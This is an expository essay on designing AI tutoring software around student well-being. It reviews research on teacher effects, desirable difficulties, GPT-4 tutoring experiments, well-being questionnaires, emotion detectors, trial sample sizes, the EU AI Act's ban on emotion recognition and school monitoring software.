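Sam's gladness is evidence that the push was worth it, but weaker evidence than it seems. Students who gave up French in April won't be there in July to say how they feel. The push also helped form the person who now approves of it, much as the monastery formed the monk. And Sam can't compare his spring with one in which the program built up to conversation more gently. If the gentler approach would have taught him as much, every theory in the table favours it, however glad he is now.

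Discomfort isn't always bad for a student. The encyclopedia compares weighing one's own present pain against future pain to going to the dentist, which doesn't feel like a sacrifice the way giving blood does. Brighouse and colleagues accept such trade-offs more readily for goods available at any age, such as physical pleasure, than for goods that only childhood offers. Sam can sleep well again in May, but a child who gives up play for years of test preparation can't get it back at thirty.

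What is good for Ines depends largely on what she wants. Someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't get that by merely having the experience of writing one. If Ines wants to be able to argue a case, a finished essay won't satisfy her either. If she wants only the mark, the essay will be enough, at least until the exam. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high school students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 later did worse without it. Satisfying a student's wish today can therefore easily frustrate a more important one.

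Autonomy, which appears on most lists and among Ryan and Deci's needs, gives reasons both for and against doing as Ines asks. Doing so seems to respect her autonomy, but Brighouse and colleagues describe autonomy as an ability to make and act on well-informed, well-considered judgements, and she can't develop that ability by handing the judgements over. Still, if she is caring for a sick parent and has four deadlines this week, having part of the work done may be best for her on any of these theories.

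### What a designer can specify without settling the dispute

Skelton expects the theories to overlap a good deal in practice. Even under hedonism, the narrowest, friendship, intellectual activity and play tend to be worth promoting, because people enjoy them. The overlap is probably widest for harms. Lost sleep, humiliation and isolation make a student's life worse on almost any account, so a designer can write limits against them without choosing a theory. Tally could be barred from sending reminders after nine in the evening or publishing a ranking of its weakest students, and required to end a session when the work is done. It could also be required to give honest feedback, because a student who wrongly believes she has mastered fractions will be worse off on every theory once she finds out.

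Another rule can be applied without weights. Brighouse and colleagues hold that, among equally effective ways of getting a child to learn, the best is the one that least compromises the goods of childhood. If two versions of Tally produce the same gain on an unaided test but fewer students dread the second, the company should release the second.

The agreement does not settle how to trade one good against another. Suppose students dread one version of an algorithm but score two points higher with it. The agreement does not determine how much dread two points would justify, and Brighouse and colleagues admit that they have no method for putting the parts of flourishing on one scale. They mention that some education researchers take weights from panels of experts, which produces a number but leaves people to dispute the choice of panel. Lindblom (2018), in *Goods, Principles, and Values in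 the Brighouse, Ladd, Loeb and Swift Framework*, would rather base the framework on an overlapping consensus of values than on flourishing. That suits a public school, where parents will never all share one theory of the good life, but a consensus may not settle the very trade-offs that a designer has to make.

### Whether teaching should aim at well-being

White, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Cultivating long-term well-being through transformative undergraduate education*, argue that universities should count well-being as part of student success. They write that universities now judge themselves mainly by grades and by how many students stay and graduate. They propose six elements to develop: belonging, agency (the sense that one can influence one's own life), purpose, identity, civic engagement and financial well-being.

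White and colleagues base their case largely on surveys of graduates by the polling company Gallup, which linked six college experiences to well-being later in life. These include having a mentor and working on a project for a term or more. Only 3% of graduates reported all six. About 63% had at least one professor who made them excited about learning, but only about 20% to 32% reported each of the other experiences. White and colleagues conclude that universities should build such experiences into the curriculum, where all students get them, rather than leave them to clubs and unpaid internships.

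The evidence is correlational. Confident or well-off students may find mentors more easily and also do better afterwards, so giving everyone a mentor might achieve less than the surveys suggest. *The importance of belonging for well-being in college students* (Romeo, Stanislaw and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 369 American college students, supports the emphasis on belonging but has the same weakness, since being happier may make students feel that they belong. The argument also concerns undergraduates, and civic engagement or financial security would mean something quite different for Nora. Still, the ethical part of the argument doesn't depend on Gallup's findings, because if education exists to help people's lives go well, an institution that never considers whether they do is ignoring its purpose.

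Docherty and Biega are wary of scoring well-being at all. They write about digital platforms in general, but much of their argument also applies to schools. Ideas of living well differ between cultures, and questionnaires about personal happiness reflect an individualistic view that fits poorly where people give more weight to duty and social harmony. Well-being also depends on income, housing, pollution and discrimination, which users don't control, so an individual score makes a social problem look like a personal one. For example, if Amira's score falls because her family has moved into one room, a well-being app might send her breathing exercises, which would not address the overcrowding.

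Docherty and Biega also reject usage data as a substitute for measuring well-being. They compared standard engagement metrics with an eight-question test for internet addiction and concluded that only two of the questions were likely to match visible changes in usage logs. The rest concern matters such as lying to relatives or risking a job. Heavy use may also be a way of coping with stress, in which case cutting it leaves the cause in place. They advise platforms against collecting far more personal data to tell these cases apart. They prefer reducing known harms, letting users help decide what "well" means, and sometimes not building the product.

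White and colleagues have a good answer to part of this. They mostly propose changes to universities rather than to students. They include money among the six elements, and they praise Bates College in Maine for helping students afford unpaid internships. A university could also report well-being only for whole groups, so that the institution is responsible for addressing a low figure. Schools that refuse to measure well-being will still use grades, graduation rates and minutes of use as targets.

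Docherty and Biega could reply that a group score still averages answers to questions that somebody chose, and that a university could raise its average by admitting richer students. Both points are fair, but the strongest form of their cultural argument is harder to defend. If well-being were only what each culture says it is, they could not object to inequality in a culture that approved of it, yet their case assumes that poverty and discrimination make people's lives worse. The more defensible position is that people across cultures can agree on many harms, while students and their communities have a large say in the rest.

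Random assignment solves part of the problem of blame. If a company randomly assigns students to two versions of Tally, crowded homes will be about equally common in both groups, so a clear difference in well-being is probably due to the software. But the comparison can't separate Tally's effect on Amira's low score from that of her housing, and it doesn't justify treating the score as her own failure.

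## Whether learning gains can stand in for well-being

Since well-being is so hard to define and score, a company might decide to leave it out. It would reward Tally for what students learn, measured by a test they take without help, and let the rest of their lives take care of itself. That would already be a large improvement on rewarding minutes of use. The case for stopping there has four premises:

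1. What students learn improves their lives later, so a tutor that raises learning also raises well-being, after a delay.
2. Schools exist to teach, and the software they buy should help with that job.
3. Tests measure learning more reliably than surveys measure mood.
4. A child's happiness is mainly her family's business, because they know her better than a school or a company does.

A single goal also makes it easier to hold a company to its promises. If Tally's makers promised both learning and happiness, they could excuse poor test results by pointing to students like Nora, who is cheerful in maths but learns nothing. But the four premises support the conclusion only if raising learning doesn't make students unhappy, or if they later gain more happiness than they lose. Otherwise the company has to weigh learning against happiness, which it hoped to avoid.

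### Learning and later life

Much of the evidence on learning and later life comes from comparing teachers. Economists estimate a teacher's "value-added", meaning how much better her students do than similar students with other teachers, and then follow those students for years. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff found in 2014 that teachers who raise test scores also raise college attendance and earnings. According to *The Effects of Teacher Quality on Adult Criminal Justice Contact* (Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov, 2021), they estimated that replacing the 5% of teachers with the lowest value-added for one year would raise students' combined lifetime earnings by about $250,000 per classroom.

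Rose and colleagues linked the school records of more than 1.7 million students in North Carolina to the state's arrest records. Teachers who raised test scores also raised college attendance, by about as much as in the earlier study, but had no detectable effect on whether their students were arrested between the ages of 16 and 21. Teachers who improved attendance and discipline did reduce later trouble with the law. A teacher one standard deviation better than average at this reduced it by 2% to 4%, depending on the outcome measured.

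Jackson (2018), in *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, studied high school graduation in the same state, using the records of about 574,000 ninth-graders, mostly aged 14 or 15. He combined each student's absences, suspensions, course grades and on-time promotion to tenth grade into a "behaviour index". He then estimated how much each English or maths teacher improved the index and, separately, test scores.

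Teachers who were good at raising test scores were often not good at improving behaviour, and vice versa. The working-paper version, Jackson (2016), gives the correlation between the two effects as 0.22, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, Jackson's summary for general readers in Education Next, reports that nearly 40% of teachers in the bottom third for behaviour were above average for test scores. Compared with an average teacher, one at the 85th percentile for test scores raised a student's chance of graduating on time by about 0.12 percentage points, while one at the 85th percentile for behaviour raised it by about 1.46 points.

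The twelvefold difference is probably partly due to how Jackson built the index. A student who repeats ninth grade is already behind schedule for graduation, so an index that includes grades and promotion is much closer to the outcome than a maths test. Teachers can also award higher grades without improving anything else. But Jackson found similar patterns when he used tenth-grade marks, which the ninth-grade teacher has less power to inflate. Rose and colleagues left grades out of their index and counted absences and suspensions from the following year. Behaviour still predicted later arrests, but test scores did not.

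Good behaviour isn't the same as well-being, since a frightened student who never misses school would do well on Jackson's index. In the data that Rose and colleagues used, tests, behaviour and study habits together explained no more than 4% of teachers' effects on arrests. So learning does improve some parts of later life, but a school that looked only at test scores would overlook many of the teachers who do the most good, and even with a wider set of records it would miss most of what they do.

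### Happiness in class

Blazar and Kraft (2017), in *Teacher and Teaching Effects on Students' Attitudes and Behaviors*, come closer to measuring well-being because they asked children how they felt in a survey. Their data cover 310 fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in 52 schools in the eastern United States. Students rated five statements about being happy in class on a scale from totally untrue to totally true. The survey analyses included between 51 and 111 teachers, depending on the outcome, which is fewer than the test analyses included.

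A teacher one standard deviation better than average raised maths scores by 0.17 or 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. The corresponding effect on happiness in class was 0.31 standard deviations. Blazar and Kraft treat this as an upper bound because they couldn't separate the teacher's influence from that of a particular group of classmates. Their adjusted figure is 0.23. Teachers therefore seem to affect how children feel in class at least as much as they affect maths scores.

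Teachers who did well on one of these outcomes did not reliably do well on the other. *Challenges and Tradeoffs of Good Teaching* (Blazar and Pollard, 2023) covers the part of the same project in which researchers randomly assigned 53 teachers to classes within their schools, so principals could not give the most cheerful children to particular teachers. The experiment began with 829 students, and the main analysis of teaching practices used 666.

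| Study | Teacher effects compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Blazar and Kraft | Two different maths tests | 0.64 |
| Blazar and Kraft | Maths tests and happiness in class | −0.09 and −0.21, neither distinguishable from zero |
| Blazar and Pollard | Maths tests and engagement or happiness in class | −0.42 and −0.38 |
| Jackson | Test scores and behaviour | 0.22 |

If both effects follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.4 means that about 18% of teachers are above average at both, compared with 25% if the two were unrelated. The conflict is real, but many teachers are exceptions to it. When Blazar and Pollard left out a few unusual teachers, the correlation for one of the two tests weakened to −0.24 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. The two studies also use the same dataset, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

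More encouragingly, Blazar and Kraft cite two studies in which teachers who raised achievement also tended to raise students' motivation or effort, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. Motivation and effort are closer to learning than happiness is, so all these results could be right. A teacher may get children to work hard and learn a lot in lessons they don't much enjoy.

Blazar and Pollard looked for an explanation in videotaped lessons. Teachers who scored one standard deviation higher on "ambitious" maths teaching, which includes complex tasks and comparing different ways to represent a problem, lowered students' engagement and happiness by 0.37 standard deviations. They also raised maths scores, by between 0.11 and 0.17 standard deviations according to the paper's text, but by 0.18 and 0.26 according to its results table.

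This is weaker evidence than the correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned teachers but not teaching methods. Without adjustments for the teachers' other practices, the fall in engagement was only 0.14 and could have been due to chance. Blazar and Pollard also linked teachers' mathematical errors to more happiness in class, which contradicts Blazar and Kraft's earlier finding of less happiness. It would be unwise to design a tutor around any one of these estimates.

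Some teachers are good at both raising maths scores and engaging students. Blazar and Pollard compared six of them with six teachers who also raised maths scores but had low student engagement. Observers watched their lessons without knowing which group each teacher was in. Five of the six high-engagement teachers used active tasks, such as finding equivalent fractions with egg cartons and counters, compared with three of the low-engagement teachers. Four of the high-engagement teachers had well-established routines, compared with two of the others. With so few teachers, these differences are only suggestions about what to try.

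The exceptions may matter more for software than for schools. A company can give its best version of Tally to every student, while a district can't easily copy its best teacher. If one version in ten raises both scores and happiness, the company needs to find it only once. But a company that compares versions by test scores alone may well choose one that raises scores slightly more and makes students miserable.

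### Schools, families and reliable tests

These findings also weaken the claim that happiness should be left to families. Teachers affect how children feel in class whether or not anyone holds them responsible for it, and software that children use every day probably does too. Amira's parents can comfort her in the evening, but they didn't choose Tally and can't see how it responds to her during the school day.

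Families disagree about how children should live, and many would object to a company recording their child's moods in order to improve them, but these are weak reasons to ignore distress that an educational program itself causes.

Even if schools exist to teach, they must also avoid harming students, just as a bus company must avoid injuring its passengers. Teaching also covers more than a fractions test can measure. Brighouse and colleagues, for example, include the ability to form healthy relationships among the things schools should develop, and a tutor rewarded only for maths gains would get no credit for helping with that.

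Year-to-year correlations support the premise about reliability less than they first seem to. Blazar and Kraft found that children's happiness scores in one year had a correlation of only 0.38 with their scores the year before, compared with 0.75 and 0.77 for the two maths tests. But the happiness questions were about "this class", and the children had changed classes. A child who was happy with one teacher and miserable with the next should give different answers, so some of the instability reflects real change rather than error. Within a single survey, answers to the five happiness questions were about as consistent with one another as answers to the questions on the project's own maths test.

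An unreliable measure can also work well for comparing large groups. Suppose the worst, that all of the instability is random error and the survey's reliability is only 0.38. If a new version of Tally truly raises happiness by 0.1 standard deviations, the survey will show a smaller difference:

$$0.1\times\sqrt{0.38}\approx 0.06$$

With 5,000 students randomly assigned to each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.02, so the company would probably detect it. The same survey would be far too noisy to judge Amira on her own. But adding students won't help if the questions measure the wrong thing or if teachers coach students on their answers. Partly for that reason, Blazar and Kraft advise against rushing to use such surveys in high-stakes decisions.

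And however reliable a maths test is, it still measures only maths.

### When learning feels worse

Research on learning suggests that a company would be mistaken to reward Tally for keeping students comfortable. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in introductory physics classes at Harvard to either a polished lecture or an active session on the same material, in which they tried problems in groups before seeing the solutions. The students switched formats for a second topic. They learned more in the active sessions but felt they had learned less, and both differences were roughly half a standard deviation.

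Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?*, connect this result to "desirable difficulties", study methods that slow students down at first but help them remember later. Examples include spreading practice over several days, mixing different types of problems and recalling an answer instead of rereading it. Students can mistake the extra effort for failure, and a smooth explanation can make them think they understand more than they do. Favero and colleagues worry that chatbots make these misjudgments worse by giving quick, fluent answers.

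The mismatch isn't universal. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, found that students felt they learned more in the active session than in the lecture. They already had degrees and at least a year of medical training, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. The survey in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* is closer to the Harvard result. About 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. This is only an association, since the classes may have differed in other ways.

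Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups in research-methods workshops either to take part in a computer experiment and analyse their own data or to hear about the experiment and use ready-made data. Students in the active groups had higher knowledge and confidence, but not higher satisfaction. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

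These studies mostly concern students' opinions of a class. They show that a tutor rewarded for ratings such as "I learned a lot today" could end up giving smooth explanations instead of useful practice. A student can believe she learned little and still enjoy the class, so the studies don't show that good teaching makes students unhappy.

Confusion is a clearer example of a bad feeling that can help learning. Sidney D'Mello, Arthur Graesser and colleagues (2014) had students discuss research methods with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student, who sometimes contradicted each other. The contradictions alone made no difference to learning, but students who were confused by them did better on later tests, probably because they had to work out who was right. In earlier work, D'Mello and Graesser described how students who resolve their confusion return to the task, while those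 who stay stuck tend to become frustrated and then bored.

A tutor penalized for every frown would therefore step in too early. When Amira stares at 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 and can't see what's wrong, a minute of confusion may be the most valuable part of her lesson. An hour of it would probably be useless, and if the same thing happened every day, she might come to hate maths. The momentary feeling is the same in all three cases, so a reward based only on that feeling would score them the same. Tally would need to track how long the confusion lasted and whether it ended in understanding.

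This also suggests that children in the classes with ambitious teaching may have been less happy because they were thinking harder, and that they may be glad of it later. Neither the survey nor the maths test shows whether they were making a useful effort or were just miserable for a year.

### Testing without the tool

Even a company that cares only about learning can measure the wrong thing. For example, in an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (PNAS, 2025), nearly a thousand students in a Turkish high school practised maths and then took an exam without help. Some practised with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Others used a GPT-4 tutor with instructions to give hints instead of solutions and teachers' notes about common mistakes. The rest had only their books and notes.

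| Group | Practice score compared with books and notes | Later exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

A company that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both versions were very successful. Students with the ordinary version probably asked for answers and copied them. Students with the hint-giving version did far better in practice too, but showed no clear gain on the exam. Students who used the ordinary version didn't realise they had learned less, so asking them wouldn't have uncovered the problem.

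GPT-4 is now several generations old, but a better model wouldn't necessarily remove the danger. Copying from a model that made fewer mistakes would produce even higher practice scores. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis (a study that combines results from many others), found no significant difference in learning effects between versions of ChatGPT, even though GPT-4 reasons better than its predecessor. The classroom tasks may rarely have needed the extra ability. The finding covers old versions, so it may not apply to current ones.

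The design of the help seems to matter more. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, concludes that a system that is not allowed to give answers and asks students to reflect on their strategy can help them manage their own learning. An older trial with 274 participants, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, found a learning gain of 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% without help. Favero and colleagues also cite a trial in which students with a carefully designed AI tutor learned more than twice as much in less time than those in an active-learning class.

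StudentBench also found learning gains from AI tutoring when students were tested without the tutor. These results are consistent with Bastani and colleagues, who found that the harm depended on how students could use the model. A company can find out whether its tutor helps or harms learning only by testing students without it, preferably a few weeks later.

### Alpha School

Alpha School, a group of private schools that began in Austin, Texas, has become a public test of letting software direct most academic work. Its students spend about two hours a day on learning software, with targets to meet, and the rest of the day on workshops and projects. Adults called guides motivate and help them but don't teach conventional lessons. In October 2025 Wired reported that some parents had withdrawn their children from the campus in Brownsville, Texas, and said the pressure to meet the software's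 targets had distressed children.

The school's public account of its students is very different. It promises parents that children will love school and says its students learn about twice as fast as others, based on their progress on MAP, a widely used standardised test. It also says that finishing academic work in two hours leaves time for activities that children enjoy more.

Both accounts could be true. If 95 of every 100 students thrive and five dread every morning, the average test gain and the average answer to a question about loving school will both look excellent. Interviews with parents who left can show that something went badly wrong for particular children, but not how often. Satisfied families are not a fair sample either, because any survey of current students leaves out those who have left.

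The test results may also reflect which families choose Alpha. Many pay high fees, and their children might have made fast progress at another school too. A better study would allocate places by lottery at campuses with too many applicants and follow every child who entered the lottery, including those who later left. Researchers would test the children's maths outside the software and also ask about their sleep, their friends and whether they dread the school day.

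## Measuring student well-being

Researchers measure student well-being with several instruments, from a questionnaire given to 15-year-olds every few years to software that estimates a student's mood every five minutes. The faster instruments mostly measure momentary feelings, while those that come closer to measuring overall well-being are too slow for an automated tutor that acts every minute.

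### Questionnaires

The simplest instrument is a single question: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?" Students take a few seconds to answer on a scale from 0 to 10, and each decides what matters in her own life. But a low score doesn't identify the cause, which could be a student's sleep, friends or streak in a learning app. A single answer is also noisy, because a student who has just quarrelled with a friend may give a lower number than she would have the day before.

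The WHO-5, a World Health Organization questionnaire, has five statements about the past two weeks, such as feeling cheerful or waking up rested. Students rate how often each was true on a scale from 0 to 5, and the total is multiplied by four to give a score from 0 to 100. Clinicians often treat a score of 50 or below as a reason to check for depression. A review by Topp and colleagues (2015) found that this threshold correctly identified 86% of people with depression and 81% of those without it.

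At those rates, if 100 of a school's 1,000 students are depressed, the WHO-5 would flag 86 of them, along with 171 who are not depressed, so two out of three flagged students would be false alarms. A counsellor can identify the false alarms by talking to the students, but a program that automatically labelled all 257 as depressed would do a lot of damage.

The best-known international source of such data is PISA, a study of 15-year-olds in about 90 countries run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The *PISA 2018 Well-being Framework* distinguishes three dimensions of well-being, plus students' view of their life as a whole, and combines objective and subjective indicators. In 2018, countries could also use a separate well-being questionnaire. *PISA 2025 International Options* proposed optional questionnaires covering technology, parents and science teachers,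 but not well-being.

The field trial for the 2025 round included the life-satisfaction question, but the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs PISA in the United States, proposed deleting it from the American version. NCES's *Program for International Student Assessment 2025 (PISA 2025) Main Study* (2023) gives the reason as "USA objects to questions about health/well-being." *Program for International Student Assessment 2025 (PISA 2025) Main Study Update* (Burg, 2024) reports that after the trial, the international organisers removed many other questions so that all students could answer the same questionnaire, meant to take about 35 minutes.

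*Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the OECD's 2025 results, includes bullying, truancy and lateness in its headline findings on school life, but not life satisfaction. It also links bullying to a weaker sense of belonging at school, even after accounting for the socio-economic backgrounds of students and schools. Belonging is only one part of well-being, since a student can feel she belongs at school and still be miserable at home.

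### Check-ins and observers

A company could instead use experience sampling, which means asking students a few times a week how they feel at that moment. D'Mello (2021) points out in *Improving student engagement in and with digital learning technologies* that this avoids errors of memory, but students may still give answers that make them look good.

Repeated check-ins are useful because random errors partly cancel out. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between students. If one check-in has reliability *r*, the average of *k* check-ins has reliability

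$$R=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If *r* is 0.3, ten check-ins give a reliability of about 0.81. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but ten check-ins on the day of a quarrel would all mostly reflect the quarrel. Each check-in also interrupts the student. If Tally asks Amira how she feels just as she starts to see why 2/5 is wrong, the question may disrupt the experience it is meant to measure.

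Trained observers can record students' feelings without interrupting them. In one widely used method, an observer watches each student in turn for up to 20 seconds and records the first recognisable feeling, such as boredom or confusion. A round of 25 students takes about eight minutes, so a 50-minute lesson allows only about six observations of each. Observers must first show that they agree with an experienced colleague, but both could easily mistake a student's thinking for boredom. D'Mello adds that observation takes too much labour for long-term use on a large scale, and observers can't watch students at home.

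### Detectors

Automatic detectors are supposed to make this cheap. Engineers record signals while students work, such as clicks or video of their faces, and collect judgements of how the students feel from observers or the students themselves. A learning program finds patterns that link the signals to the judgements, and the engineers then test it on students it hasn't seen. D'Mello describes four examples:

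| Program | Signals | What the detector estimated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inq-ITS (science) | Logs | Activity unrelated to the task's goal | About 41% better than guessing |
| GuruTutor (biology) | Eye movements | Mind-wandering | More than twice as good as guessing |
| Physics Playground (game) | Face, body movement and logs | Boredom, confusion, frustration, delight and concentration | About 37% better than guessing |
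| Algebra Nation (maths) | Logs | 18 states, including boredom and happiness | Average correlation of 0.25 with students' own reports |

When two answers are equally likely, a 37% improvement on guessing means being right about 69 times in 100 instead of 50. That accuracy could help a researcher find the dull parts of a game, but a tutor that acted on every estimate would make a lot of mistakes.

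The strongest test of whether detectors can infer students' feelings at scale followed 69,174 students on Algebra Nation over a semester. The researchers counted 22 kinds of activity, such as pausing a video or taking a quiz, in the five minutes before a student reported how she felt. Correlations between the detectors' predictions and students' reports ranged from 0.08 for surprise to 0.34 for happiness. A correlation of 0.25 means that a detector accounts for only about 6% of the variation in students' ranked answers. But the models worked about as well on geometry students as on the algebra students whose data they were built on, so the weak signal was probably real.

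Like a noisy survey, a weak detector can still help compare large groups if its errors are random. But the errors may not be random when a company changes its product. Suppose a detector was trained on data in which students who often paused videos tended to be happy, and the new version of the app has shorter videos that need fewer pauses. The detector would show a fall in happiness even if students felt the same as before. The company would have to ask students using the new version how they feel, so the detector can't fully replace surveys.

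The same feeling can also mean different things in different tasks. D'Mello notes that frustration in a difficult game may be part of the fun, while frustration in a simple vocabulary exercise probably isn't.

### Attendance and sleep

Schools already record absences, so the data costs nothing extra to collect, and it doesn't depend on students' opinions. In the 2025 PISA results, truancy was linked to students' sense of belonging in 76 school systems. But students also miss school because they have flu or are looking after a parent, and the frightened student from the last section never misses a day. Attendance is therefore a poor measure of well-being, though a fall in a student's attendance is a good reason to ask her what is wrong.

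Sleep is a closer measure of well-being, since tiredness harms almost everyone. Students can keep a diary, which relies on memory, or wear a wristband, which estimates sleep mainly from movement and may count lying still as sleeping. App logs are a cruder measure. If a student opens a lesson at 11:50 p.m., the log shows that he is awake then, but not whether he falls asleep soon afterward or watches videos until two. Logs also miss students who stay up using other apps. Still, a company could count lessons opened after a set hour without having to ask students anything, and reducing that number would do little harm.

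### Why students' answers can mislead

Questionnaires remain the most direct way to find out how students think their lives are going, but students compare themselves with different people. In D'Mello's example, students rate the statement "I am engaged in my maths class". One student may think being engaged means doing five hours of homework a day, while another thinks it means turning up to class.

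Such differences can reverse a result. *Promise and Paradox* (West et al., 2016) found that students at sought-after charter schools in Boston made larger test-score gains than students at ordinary district schools, but rated themselves lower on self-control and conscientiousness. One likely explanation is that the charter schools had stricter standards, so their students judged themselves more harshly. The same could happen with well-being. If Tally shows Amira how cheerful her classmates say they are, she may lower her own score without feeling any worse.

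Students also answer differently when their answers have consequences. A boy who knows that a low score will lead to a call to his parents may give a high one however he feels. A teacher whose pay depends on the class average has a reason to run the survey just after a party. Companies can reduce these pressures by keeping answers confidential and not using them to set grades or pay, but then nobody can use the survey to find and help individual students.

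Unhappy students are probably more likely to be missing from the results. *PISA 2025* (2026), by the Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment and UCL Institute of Education, found that pupils in England who didn't respond were slightly more likely to have been eligible for free school meals or to receive support for special educational needs. The problem can be worse in a software trial, because the software itself may drive unhappy students away.

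Suppose a company gives its new version to 1,000 students. Of these, 900 have an average life satisfaction of 7.5 and 100 have an average of 3, so the true average is 7.05. The new version changes nobody's life satisfaction, but 50 of the unhappy students find it unbearable and quit before the survey. The average among those who remain is

$$\frac{900\times 7.5+50\times 3}{950}\approx 7.26$$

The company would measure a 0.21-point improvement that didn't happen. Including more students would not fix this, because the same share would quit. The company would have to follow up with the students who quit and include their answers.

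Surveys are also slow. Pupils in England took the PISA tests and questionnaire between February and May 2025. The national report on their test scores came out in September 2026, and the volume on their questionnaire answers is due in December. Smaller surveys are faster. *Parent, pupil and learner voice* (2026), from England's Department for Education, published answers in February 2026 that were collected in October 2025.

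A company can survey its own users in a day, but even that is too slow to guide a tutor's individual decisions. If Amira uses Tally for 30 minutes a week and it makes one decision a minute, Tally makes 180 decisions in six weeks. One answer about her life at the end can't show which decisions helped. The survey is more useful for comparing whole versions of Tally, and only if enough students answer it.

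### How many students a trial needs

Suppose Tally's makers want to know whether a new version raises life satisfaction by 0.1 points on the 0-to-10 scale. They randomly assign each student to the old or the new version. Students' answers vary a lot, with a standard deviation (σ) of 2 points. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference (δ) of 0.1, and accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of students it needs in each group is

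$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\,(1.960+0.842)^2\times 2^2}{0.1^2}\approx 6{,}280$$

The two *z* values are points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and 80% the company chose. Because δ is squared, detecting a change half as large would take four times as many students, or about 25,000 in each group.

Schools often want whole classes to use the same version, which makes the trial less efficient. Classmates share a teacher, a timetable and sometimes a bully, so 25 students from one class provide less information than 25 from different classes. The intra-class correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that lies between classes. With classes of *m* students, the number needed in each group becomes

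$$n_{\text{classes}}=n\,[1+(m-1)\rho]=6{,}280\times(1+24\times 0.05)\approx 13{,}800$$

That is about 550 classes for each version, or 1,100 in total. A large app company could manage this, but a single school district usually couldn't. The Tennessee trial of Khan Academy covered only 18 schools.

The ρ of 0.05 is an assumption, and the required sample size depends heavily on it. *Measuring student well-being in adolescence* (Courtney, Hernández-Torrano and colleagues) analysed PISA 2018 answers from 61,722 students in nine countries and found very little variation in well-being between schools. If the same is true of classes and ρ is only 0.01, the company needs about 7,800 students per group. But answers to a question about happiness in one particular class would depend much more on the teacher. Blazar and Kraft's upper estimate of the teacher effect, 0.31 standard deviations, implies that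 about 10% of the variation lies between teachers. With ρ at 0.1, the company would need over 21,000 students per group.

Asking students both before and after the trial reduces the number of students needed. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, adjusting for the first cuts that number by a quarter, to about 4,700 per group when the company assigns students individually.

A change of 0.1 in average life satisfaction can matter because it may reflect much larger changes for some students. In an earlier round of PISA, according to the education magazine Tes, students least exposed to bullying had an average life satisfaction of 7.47, compared with 6.35 for those most exposed. Moving about one student in eleven from the lower figure to the higher would raise the overall average by 0.1. A fractions program is unlikely to do that much good, but one that did that much harm would be a serious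 problem, and a trial with a few hundred students would almost certainly fail to detect it.

### Europe's ban on inferring emotions

Schools in the European Union mostly can't replace well-being surveys with cameras that infer students' emotions. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The Act's preamble gives two reasons: emotion recognition is unreliable, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and students have little power to refuse it.

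The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but a stated concern for mental health isn't enough for a school to qualify. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, also from February 2025, interpret the medical exception as covering therapeutic uses, such as those of approved medical devices. The guidelines list software meant to detect depression or burnout in schools as an example of what remains illegal.

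The Commission also interprets the ban as applying only to inferences from biometric data, data about a person's body or physical behaviour, such as face, voice, gait or typing rhythm. Article 5(1)(f) itself doesn't include that limit, which comes from the Act's preamble and its definition of emotion recognition. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban differently.

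On the Commission's reading, a European school could not legally use the Physics Playground detector in lessons, or a robot tutor that adapted to pupils' facial expressions. Algebra Nation's detector would probably be legal because it uses records of clicks and quizzes. Whether eye tracking is legal depends on its purpose. Software may track where a student looks during an online exam, but a school may not use emotion recognition to infer whether students are interested or paying attention. Questionnaires and check-ins remain legal under this article because students report their own feelings.

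The ban doesn't cover everything a child uses for learning. The guidelines allow a language app to use emotion recognition outside an educational institution, but not when a school requires students to use the app. If other laws, such as those on data protection, allowed it, Leo's app could therefore infer his emotions from his face when he practised on his own, but not when he did Spanish homework for which his school had assigned the app.

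D'Mello recommends that researchers keep only features that can't identify anyone, such as a count of smiles. This would have helped in a case he describes, in which a US school district remotely photographed students at home through their school laptops. But discarding the video doesn't get around the ban, because a system that infers a student's mood from her smiles is still inferring it from her face.

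Europe loses some possible research tools this way, and supporters of detectors could argue that the technology will become more accurate. For now the loss seems small, because the face-based results in D'Mello's review came from 137 students over two lessons, and schools can still ask students how they feel.

### Software that looks for signs of self-harm

American schools use software from companies such as Gaggle, GoGuardian and Lightspeed Systems to scan what students write in school accounts or search for on school devices. The software uses a list of words or a trained classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to flag possible signs of suicide, violence or bullying. For some products, an employee of the company reviews each flagged item before the school sees it. School staff then decide whether to talk to the student or call the parents. At night, an urgent alert may go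 to the police.

O'Daffer and colleagues (2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor students and found that most offered round-the-clock monitoring and used AI to flag content. Fewer than half described having a team of people to review the alerts.

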